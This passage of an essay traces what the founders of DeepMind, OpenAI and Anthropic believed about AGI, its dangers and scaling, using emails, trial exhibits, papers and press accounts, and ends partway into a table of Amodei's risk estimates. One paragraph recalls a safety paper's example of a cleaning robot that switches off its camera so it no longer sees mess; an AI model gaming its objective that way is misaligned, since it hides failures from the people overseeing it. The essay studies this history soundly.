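Demis Hassabis was also a research fellow at the Gatsby Unit. He had designed video games, including *Evil Genius*, and won the World Games Championships a record five times. In August 2010 he spoke about AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The journalist Hal Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis stalled just before the word "AGI", as if he had only then realised what he was about to say. Hodson was writing years later, but his description fits what Legg said at the time about researchers who avoided the term for fear of being taken for cranks.

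Hassabis had explained his plan two days before the talk, in an interview The Kurzweil Library published as *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He had decided to pursue AGI in 2005 and did a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought it "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to find the brain's algorithms and run them on silicon, without copying its cells. He said that copying the brain in detail would take at least another 50 years to produce AGI.

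The interview is good evidence that Hassabis thought AGI was feasible and was already working towards it. But he gave no date of his own and did not discuss danger, so the interview does not show that he shared Legg's fears in 2010.

Mustafa Suleyman came from outside AI research. He had helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and had worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In later accounts he is the founder most interested in what AGI could do about social problems. tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, mentions that a pitch over a poker game brought him into the company. If so, he may have become a believer partly because a friend persuaded him, though such a pitch works only on someone already fairly receptive.

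Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, which makes his book valuable on events but weaker on early beliefs, because a man who has won a Nobel Prize for his work with AI is likely to remember his first plans as clearer than they were. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled in June 2026 that he had pitched investors a two-step plan in 2010, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The 2010 interview confirms the first step, but the evidence for the slogan itself is his later recollection.

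### Why someone so worried would build it

Legg also set out a version of the careful-lab belief in a 2009 blog post. He criticised what he took to be the Singularity Institute's position, that AGI is so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could make it safe. Legg thought that relying entirely on one such project would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, funding several promising teams and dropping those that stalled. It would study general safety questions in the background until one team made serious progress, then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

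In another online exchange, Legg wrote that his aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that would probably be the one that mattered.

His argument depends on whether anyone can make a machine safe before knowing how it works, and Legg thought nobody could. In his answers to the questionnaire, he said that nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how human-level AI would work, so purely abstract safety research was bound to be shaky. A commenter on Wood's report agreed, but concluded that a theory of safety might then come too late. Legg's own Halloween scenario suggests the same danger. He also feared that once mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He seems to have favoured building AGI anyway because he believed somebody else would build it.

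DeepMind was more centralised than the organisation Legg had proposed, but the reasoning behind it was much the same.

### A bet on rewards and the brain

Legg and Hassabis both expected to reach AGI through neuroscience. Legg put particular weight on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. When critics told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, he replied that the brain uses it, specifically a form called temporal-difference learning, in which a learner adjusts its prediction of future reward whenever a later prediction differs. He argued that every such hint from the brain narrowed the set of designs an engineer had to search.

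In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because it would make the search easier and allow for less efficient algorithms. But unlike a lab that believed in scaling, which would buy chips, a lab that believed this would spend its money on clever people first.

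The two approaches did overlap, because much of Legg's thesis was about predicting sequences, which language models also do when they predict the next word. He speculated that the breakthrough would come from an algorithm that could efficiently predict many kinds of sequence. But he imagined an elegant piece of theory, and did not foresee that people would get there by training ever larger networks on internet text.

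In 2011 he said that AGI would be close once a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and transfer what it had learned from one game to another. By 2015 DeepMind had a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, but it met only half of his test because it had to learn each game from scratch.

The founders kept to their bet for a long time. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, says that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the formulas that quantify the scaling hypothesis, and fell behind for a while as a result. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis was also late to recognise the importance of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. These accounts are retrospective too, but they are easier to believe because they are unflattering to the biography's main source. DeepMind's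 founders evidently did not need to believe in scaling to expect AGI within a few decades, so evidence for scaling cannot be what first convinced them.

### The first investors

PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel spoke at the Singularity Institute's conference in 2007, and Legg mentioned him in his thesis. Thiel invested in DeepMind in 2010. The LessWrong reviewer says he liked it partly because it was a contrarian bet, and stopped investing in late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. According to AI Book Review, he was also unimpressed by the location and said that investing in AI in Britain was like investing in Cambodia.

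Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and an adviser to it. He also donated to the Singularity Institute. In May 2011 he told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that he wanted the institute to develop tools for dealing with the danger of AI, which he thought more valuable than raising awareness. He said that doing nothing would be much worse than starting too early (GiveWell, 2011). He was backing both an organisation that thought building AGI was terribly dangerous and a company that was trying to build it, and presumably saw the two as compatible.

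Other early backers included Elon Musk, the entrepreneur Scott Banister, and the venture capital firms Horizons Ventures and Thiel's Founders Fund, according to A Medley of Potpourri (2023). Nothing suggests that they all held strong views about superintelligence, and a venture capital firm can back a company just to make money. But some of the first money came from the circle around Yudkowsky's institute, one of the few places where a plan to build AGI did not sound ridiculous.

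### What Google agreed to

By 2013 DeepMind was short of money. According to the LessWrong reviewer, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked fundraising and the time it took. Facebook reportedly broke off talks with DeepMind that year, and Google announced its purchase of the company on 26 January 2014.

As conditions of the sale, DeepMind kept some independence and stayed in London, and Google agreed to an ethics board. According to 9to5Google, the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale, which gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The board's membership was secret, though all three founders were rumoured to sit on it.

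If this account is accurate, it is the best evidence that DeepMind as a company took the danger seriously. A young firm in need of cash has limited bargaining power, and the founders used some of theirs to negotiate over a technology that did not exist. Google may have thought it was sacrificing little by giving up control of something it did not expect to see for decades.

The evidence comes from a single person familiar with the deal, who spoke to Hodson. Futurism and 9to5Google repeated Hodson's reporting, so their articles add no independent confirmation. The founders' motives are also uncertain. A board that included them could have protected humanity from a careless Google, but it would also have left Hassabis and his colleagues in charge of an extremely valuable invention. Founders who cared only about keeping control would have asked for much the same contract.

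The arrangement did not reassure Musk, who had backed DeepMind. He feared what Google might do with the company, and that fear was one of the reasons for starting OpenAI.

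## What OpenAI's founding papers and court exhibits show

Musk and Altman began discussing a rival to Google in May 2015. Much of their correspondence is now public because Musk later sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had used his donations to a charity to build a business that made them rich. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Three weeks later a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

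The verdict form covered only whether Musk had sued in time, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so the jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal, though the judge told the court that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

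The emails are good evidence of early beliefs because the founders wrote them before anyone knew whether OpenAI would succeed, but lawyers and publicists on two hostile sides chose which ones to release first. Many are pitches to Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, so their writers had a reason to sound as worried or as confident as he was.

### Altman's pitch to Musk

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who was then running the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could stop itself from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and hold the technology in a nonprofit on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that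 it was probably worth a conversation.

That email contains most of the careful-lab belief, including the premise that somebody will build AGI regardless, which Altman did not argue for. In two blog posts early that year, he had already called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and argued for regulating it. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the correspondence on LessWrong, says that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the risks of advanced AI, and that they met Bostrom in 2015. Both men therefore knew the arguments before OpenAI hired anyone.

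On 24 June Altman sent Musk a five-part plan, which became Exhibit 5 at the trial. The project's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology, and Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to the whole plan, including that he would visit about once a month and that a public letter on regulation would wait until the project was under way.

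Altman wanted to keep AI from concentrating power, yet his plan gave five rich men the final say over the technology his lab would build. He was more careful about the staff's incentives, proposing to give them equity in Y Combinator so that their wealth would not depend on what they built.

In October Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November, according to Field's list of the exhibits in The Verge, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might threaten humanity. He planned to write this requirement into the bylaws and mention it in researchers' contracts.

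### An announcement written to recruit

Musk told Altman on 8 December that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". His draft described a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, without having to earn a return. He warned that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low, and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. Altman kept those sentences almost word for word, and Field found that the final text stayed close to Musk's draft.

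This was a job advertisement meant to put off people who cared mainly about money, so it encouraged self-selection, but it did not ask applicants to believe that AGI was near. Neither draft mentioned AGI, extinction or Google. The published announcement said that human-level AI could do immense good or immense damage, but also that it was hard to predict when it might come within reach. A researcher who thought AGI was a century away could have joined without embarrassment. Altman had made AGI the mission in June, so dating the founders' commitment to AGI from the announcement would put it too late.

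Early staff gave up money to join OpenAI. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to each salary and asked for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers, because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge ones. One founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The sacrifice was smaller than the salaries suggest, since each founding employee also received 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. Brockman estimated that about half that amount might eventually be worth $750,000. Some founding employees may also have joined mainly to work with Sutskever, who was already famous in the field.

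Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. If so, those who stayed valued the mission, their colleagues or the research more than a bigger salary elsewhere, though departures over pay would not have separated believers in short timelines from sceptics.

Openness helped with recruiting too. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk an essay from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, arguing that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup". Researchers who joined because they believed in open science had less in common with the founders than they probably thought. Ten years later, in closing arguments, Musk's lawyer accused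 Altman and Brockman of failing to open-source their technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

### Danger, rivalry and control

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that OpenAI essentially came out of an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting human survival ahead of AI's. In November 2015, Musk suggested naming the lab "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind, which he thought wanted to rule everybody. In the same exchange, he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he should act on that belief.

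Musk feared both that nobody would be able to control AI and that one company would control it. Starting another well-funded lab probably makes the first danger worse by adding to the race, but it helps with the second. Musk's emails are mostly about the second fear. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he thought its chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* suspects that without the argument with Page, Musk would have found some other reason to build AGI himself.

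The 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company lend this some support. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever nearly agreed, and drew up a share table that gave Musk 51.2% and 11.01% each to Altman and themselves. But they told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that they would not accept any arrangement that left one person in absolute control of AGI.

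On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He left the board the following February. In December 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis, whose name OpenAI blacked out when it published the email.

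In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, "because it seemed so hubristic". They had also let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pushed on the question of control because their equity seemed good enough. They compared themselves to experts who see no problem with AI safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. The two founders seem to have believed in AGI enough to raise money for it but not enough to plan for it, even though Sutskever had told Musk in July that there might be an actual chance of "waking up to AGI" in as little as four years.

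Sutskever seems to have been drawn mainly by AGI's promise, since most of his emails are about what it would take to build it. Brockman's motives are harder to classify. In January 2018 he wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI must not destroy the world in a race. In the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He could have meant both, since a real concern for safety can also help recruitment.

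Altman's motives are the least clear. His first email to Musk appealed to the danger of AI and to rivalry with Google, and Musk cared about both. In their letter, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In August 2018 he told Musk that he planned to take no equity in the new for-profit arm. That is some evidence against greed, but it is compatible with fear, hope or ambition.

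Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter in April 2018. The draft defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work, and the final version dropped "creative". In the published Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first. This promise is in tension with Altman's wish in 2015 to build AGI before Google, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether Google qualified. The Charter also said OpenAI expected to publish less in future, which Sutskever had told Musk privately two years earlier.

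### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded mostly from Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, chiefly to influence the lab's approach to safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. These ties meant he knew some of the people he was funding unusually well, but they also make the grant poor evidence that an independent outsider had examined OpenAI and come to agree with it.

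By OpenAI's own count, Musk gave it under $45 million and its other donors gave over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). If Open Philanthropy paid its whole grant, it supplied up to a third of the money that did not come from Musk. The money arrived 15 months after OpenAI's launch, so it cannot explain what the founders believed at the start, but it could have affected their later safety work and who came to do it.

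It may also have given effective altruists some say over the company's structure. In September 2017 Altman told Zilis, Musk's go-between, that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan to become a for-profit and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. This comes from Zilis's summary to Musk of what Altman had told her, and Altman himself favoured the nonprofit at that point. Karnofsky was still on the nonprofit's board when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019.

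### How OpenAI came to believe in scaling

In OpenAI's launch announcement, the founders said they had $1 billion in commitments from donors and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They had no plan at that point to buy enormous computers. Musk had insisted on the $1 billion figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's budgets.

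Sutskever already had reason to like large neural networks. In 2012, as a student in Toronto, he helped Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton build AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, the numbers a network learns. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). In that year's main competition, it was wrong 15.3% of the time when allowed five guesses per image, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Even so, he told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought massive computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people.

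By June 2017 Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Engineers had recently learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of GPUs, so they could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. OpenAI was also training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the program improved as it got more processors. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

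In July he told Musk that the simplest ideas about neural networks had been "right all along" and had needed only modern hardware. He argued that breakthroughs come from training runs of 7 to 10 days, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. If so, computer speed limits what anyone can discover, just as a small particle accelerator limits physicists. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

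Sutskever's change of emphasis is valuable evidence because it was private, can be dated, and followed particular results, as one would expect if exposure to those results changed his views. The evidence is imperfect because the 2017 emails also included a request that Musk pay for the hardware. But OpenAI's leaders then made a considerable sacrifice to act on the belief, giving up a purely nonprofit structure to raise billions.

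Dario Amodei, who joined OpenAI in 2016, says he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his account, it argued that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, a training goal that can make use of ever more of these, and enough numerical stability. The hypothesis covered robots and game-playing programs as well as language models. Amodei dates the document to 2017, but he has also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Both dates are before the main measurements of scaling.

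OpenAI's leaders were less sure what to scale. Sutskever and Brockman thought the most likely path to AGI was self-play, in which copies of a program compete with one another and each improvement makes the opponent harder to beat. In April 2018 Altman told Zilis that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had improved so sharply that people there were worried AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. But the systems that later made OpenAI famous learned mostly by predicting text.

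### What the scaling-law experiments measured

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, including Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Four of the ten would soon co-found Anthropic. The team trained many language models, varying their size, the amount of internet text and the amount of computation, and measured how well each predicted text that was not in its training data.

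They measured each model by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30. A perfect model would have a loss of zero, but nobody could build one because human writing is not fully predictable.

The loss followed simple power laws. As long as nothing else is holding a model back, its loss is proportional to

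*N*^(−0.076),

where *N* is the number of parameters. Similar formulas, with different exponents, hold for the amount of text and the amount of computation. The arithmetic in the last two columns follows from the published exponents.

| What increases | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000-fold |
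| Training text | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500-fold |
| Computation | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000-fold |

Ten times the computation would improve the model in the example only slightly, lowering its loss from 2.30 to 2.05, which means giving the right token about a 13% chance instead of 10%. The regularity of the improvement impressed the researchers. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range, and changing the shape of the network made little difference. A lab could therefore use small, cheap models to estimate how well a very expensive one would predict text.

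OpenAI tested this a few months later with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2 model. The loss stayed close to the predicted line, but the line did not indicate which skills would appear. When shown a few examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of them right. GPT-3 still got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, and it did no better than chance on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

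The 2020 paper was wrong about how to divide computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and his colleagues concluded that a lab with ten times the computation should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of computation because they trained it on more than four times as much text.

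Of the shared beliefs, the belief in scaling is the one best explained by exposure to evidence rather than self-selection. The people who ran the first experiments were mostly enthusiasts, so self-selection may explain why OpenAI looked before others did for a trend of loss falling with scale. It cannot explain why they found one, because the loss could have stopped falling whatever they believed. DeepMind's founders had bet on neuroscience and good algorithms, yet their researchers confirmed the trend while correcting the recipe for scaling models. That is much stronger evidence than more believers at OpenAI would have been.

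The experiments tested only part of the scaling hypothesis. They showed that larger models trained on more text predict text better, and GPT-3 showed that better prediction can bring useful skills. None of these results showed whether the trend continues all the way to AGI, or when AGI would arrive.

### Forecasts that missed

Sutskever was right that computing power was important, but he was much worse at predicting what it would achieve and when. In June 2017 he said OpenAI would master one-on-one Dota 2 in a month, but it took two months to beat the world's best players. He also expected a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or do a similar trick within six months. In December 2018 Altman was still promising such demonstrations for the following quarter, but OpenAI did not show its robot solving the cube until October 2019.

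In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that his team would "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, by the end of August. Nobody has solved them yet. He predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AI systems would consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020. He also expected convincing chatbots that could not pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation, and this fairly described GPT-3.

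He thought the hardware for AGI might be ready in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four. On that schedule, AGI could have arrived between 2023 and 2025, but OpenAI had not declared it by the end of 2025. He also thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware, which is about a ninetieth of Anthropic's present commitments.

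In December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant to the contest with Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI then took billions from Microsoft, so his forecast can't be tested. He and OpenAI's leaders agreed that it needed money.

Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Nobody had done so by January 2021. Missing a date for a robot hand did OpenAI little harm, but a lab that justifies building AGI by saying it will be careful needs to be right about safety. The scaling experiments had not tested whether OpenAI was right about that.

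## What Anthropic's founders believed, and when

Four of the researchers who measured how language models improve with size left OpenAI within about a year of publishing their results and helped found Anthropic. They had tested their belief in scaling themselves. Dario Amodei had believed for more than a decade before those tests that superintelligent machines were coming and might end the world if people built them badly.

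### A forecast from 2007

In 2007 Amodei, then a doctoral student at Princeton, told his friend Colin Heckman that the Singularity, the moment when AI overtakes the human brain, would arrive by 2040. He expected people to merge with AI. The New York Times reported the conversation shortly before Anthropic's listing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. At Princeton he read the blogs Overcoming Bias and Accelerating Future, which both covered the possibility that AI would destroy humanity. He also pushed his sister and friends to attend Singularity conferences with him.

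Another influence was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the growth of computing power and put the Singularity in 2045. Amodei's date was 2040, though the two men may not have meant quite the same event.

Most of these accounts come from people who have known for years what the founders went on to do. A high school classmate remembered Amodei as "obsessed" with building AI correctly to prevent the end of the world, which is so close to a description of Anthropic that hindsight may have shaped the memory. Heckman's memory is more credible because it includes a date, 2040, that doesn't particularly flatter Amodei. Amodei now expects AI to match "a country of geniuses" within a few years, so a friend improving the story in hindsight would probably have picked an earlier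 date.

Amodei gave a different account in an interview with Big Technology (2025), saying he came to AI through medicine. After his father died in 2006, he gave up theoretical physics for biology. He studied the retina at Princeton, where a colleague says he was attracted by the chance to understand what every cell in a population was doing, and then the proteins in and around tumours at Stanford. The problems felt "beyond human scale" to him, as if they needed thousands of researchers, and AI seemed to be the only technology that could do that much work.

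The two stories are compatible, because a person who expects superintelligence in 33 years can reasonably spend the next seven studying cells. The machine-learning results of the early 2010s seem to have convinced Amodei that it was time to work on AI, long after he had decided that it would one day be enormously important. Hassabis, by contrast, chose his neuroscience doctorate as a step towards AGI.

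Amodei considered founding a startup and leaned towards Google before he joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014. Baidu's AI team was unsure what to think of an applicant from biology. Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. So Amodei got his first job in AI because he could program, and apparently not because of his views on the Singularity.

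### What he learned at Baidu

Amodei's belief in scaling began with his work on speech recognition. He has told interviewers that, as a newcomer to the field, he tried the obvious steps of using bigger networks, more recordings and longer training, and the systems kept getting better. He wondered whether speech was a special case, and says he wasn't convinced otherwise until around 2017, when he saw early results from OpenAI's language models.

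A dated record supports the first half of this. In December 2015, two months after Amodei left Baidu, he and his former colleagues published a paper on Deep Speech 2, a system that transcribed English and Mandarin. Its error rate, the share of words it got wrong, fell by about 40% with every tenfold increase in training speech. If *D* is the number of hours of speech, the error rate was roughly proportional to

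*D*^(−0.22),

so halving the errors took about 23 times as much speech. Larger networks also made fewer errors than smaller ones.

In December 2017, two years before OpenAI's scaling-law paper, Diamos and other colleagues of Amodei's at Baidu reported similar power laws for translation, language modelling and image recognition as well as speech. They had the same evidence as Amodei and came to much the same conclusion about scaling, but they did not go on to found a company devoted to preventing catastrophe. The evidence can explain their shared view of scaling, but Amodei's fear had to come from somewhere else, and the blogs he read at Princeton are the obvious candidate.

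In the 2026 podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that he still held the hypothesis he had in 2017, when by his account he wrote the "Big Blob of Compute" document. He thinks progress has gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he would not have predicted how far ahead AI would get in writing code. This is his own assessment of his prediction, but he has held the view through nine years in which a flattening of the trend would have embarrassed him, and outsiders can also measure that trend.

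### Friends, housemates and backers

Anthropic's other founders came to AI by various routes. Jared Kaplan had been a tenured professor of theoretical physics at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark was a technology journalist. Daniela Amodei worked at the payments company Stripe before OpenAI, and had presumably heard about the Singularity from her brother by then. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, Ben Mann published a post about becoming an effective altruist.

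Chris Olah's interest in AI safety is on record from June 2016, when he, Dario Amodei and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described practical ways a machine could do harm by accident. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going round it, or switch off its camera so that it could no longer see any mess. The six argued that researchers could usually discuss such accidents without bringing in extreme scenarios. This was sensible advice for winning over sceptical engineers. It also shows that Amodei, who had been talking about superintelligence for years, was already writing about danger in milder terms for a professional audience.

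The Amodeis and Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, shared a group house in the Glen Park area of San Francisco that over the years housed more than half of Anthropic's founding team, according to a Wall Street Journal profile summarised by Freedom Bunker (2026). This makes it hard to separate self-selection from socialisation, because people move in with those they already get on with and then talk with them for years.

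Living together also makes the founders' agreement less informative. If the judgments of seven founders had a correlation of 0.5, for example, their combined opinion would be worth 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent opinions. Anthropic's founders hardly had to look for like-minded partners, as founders do in Parker's model.

Early investors came from the same circles. Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million. He was then the best-known donor in effective altruism and was later jailed for defrauding FTX's customers. About $500 million of the round came from FTX, roughly 70% of the first $704 million Anthropic raised.

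When Anthropic had no product, it needed investors who either cared about its purpose or would bet on its staff, and Bankman-Fried may have done both. Anthropic no longer depends on such people. By February 2026 its investors included Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Amodei had reportedly thought Thiel's donation to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign "morally worthy of condemnation".

### Why they left OpenAI

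Amodei resigned from OpenAI at the end of 2020, and much of his circle left with him. Their departure is usually explained by concerns about safety. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) reported that the founders said they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several former employees said the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Amodei and Altman had played a part.

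An August 2026 profile in The Information described the safety dispute at OpenAI, according to *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In 2018 Amodei pushed through a rule that OpenAI must review its core research before publication, to keep technical details from competitors. In 2019 his safety team delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months because it feared that GPT-3, then unfinished, would become an AGI that nobody could control. Colleagues compared his department to a self-righteous priesthood. He wrote his most important memos on a computer with no internet connection, printed them out and carried them to the office.

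This account has passed through former colleagues, a reporter and a translator, so its details may be exaggerated. If the Microsoft story is true, Amodei's fear did not come mainly from data, because no experiment had shown that GPT-3 was close to AGI. His caution also appears sincere, since it lost him the goodwill of colleagues and he hand-delivered his memos, which few people would do just for show.

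Amodei has denied the popular account that the group left over the Microsoft deal or over selling the technology, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

The safety account and the personal one overlap heavily. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone will care a lot about the character of the person in charge of it, so "I don't trust Altman" is both a personal complaint and a safety argument. The two accounts would predict different behaviour if Altman had offered to adopt every policy Amodei wanted, because a group that objected only to the policies should then have stayed, while one that distrusted him should still have left. Amodei's remarks to Fridman suggest distrust, as does a joke among Anthropic's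 staff, who according to 新智元 call their own hostility to Altman "Sama Derangement Syndrome". But nearly all the testimony comes from the people who left or their later employees, and both groups have an obvious reason to prefer a story about principle.

Which account is right makes little difference to the make-up of the two labs. A group that was unusually worried, unusually loyal to Amodei, or both, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Without anyone having to change their mind, Anthropic started out more uniform than OpenAI had been, and OpenAI lost some of the people most inclined to slow it down.

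### The memo of 2022

In an internal memo the year after Anthropic's founding, Amodei wrote that the current trajectory of AI development made him think there was "a 20 to 30 percent chance" that AGI would lead to the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He also thought that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Washington Post found the memo in court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Post's report.

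The memo is among the best evidence of what Amodei believed at the time. It was private, it predates Anthropic's commercial success, and he wrote it for people who could have challenged the figure. But a chief executive writing to his staff also wants to motivate them, and a one-in-four chance of the end of the world would make their work feel important.

Amodei's behaviour that year was consistent with the number. Anthropic, then about 50 people, finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Amodei decided not to release it, partly because he did not want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and in 2024 Amodei still only suspected it had been right.

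He has given similar figures since, about events that he described in slightly different ways.

| When and where | Chance given | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, internal memo | 20–30% | AGI leading to humanity's "destruction or permanent stunting" |
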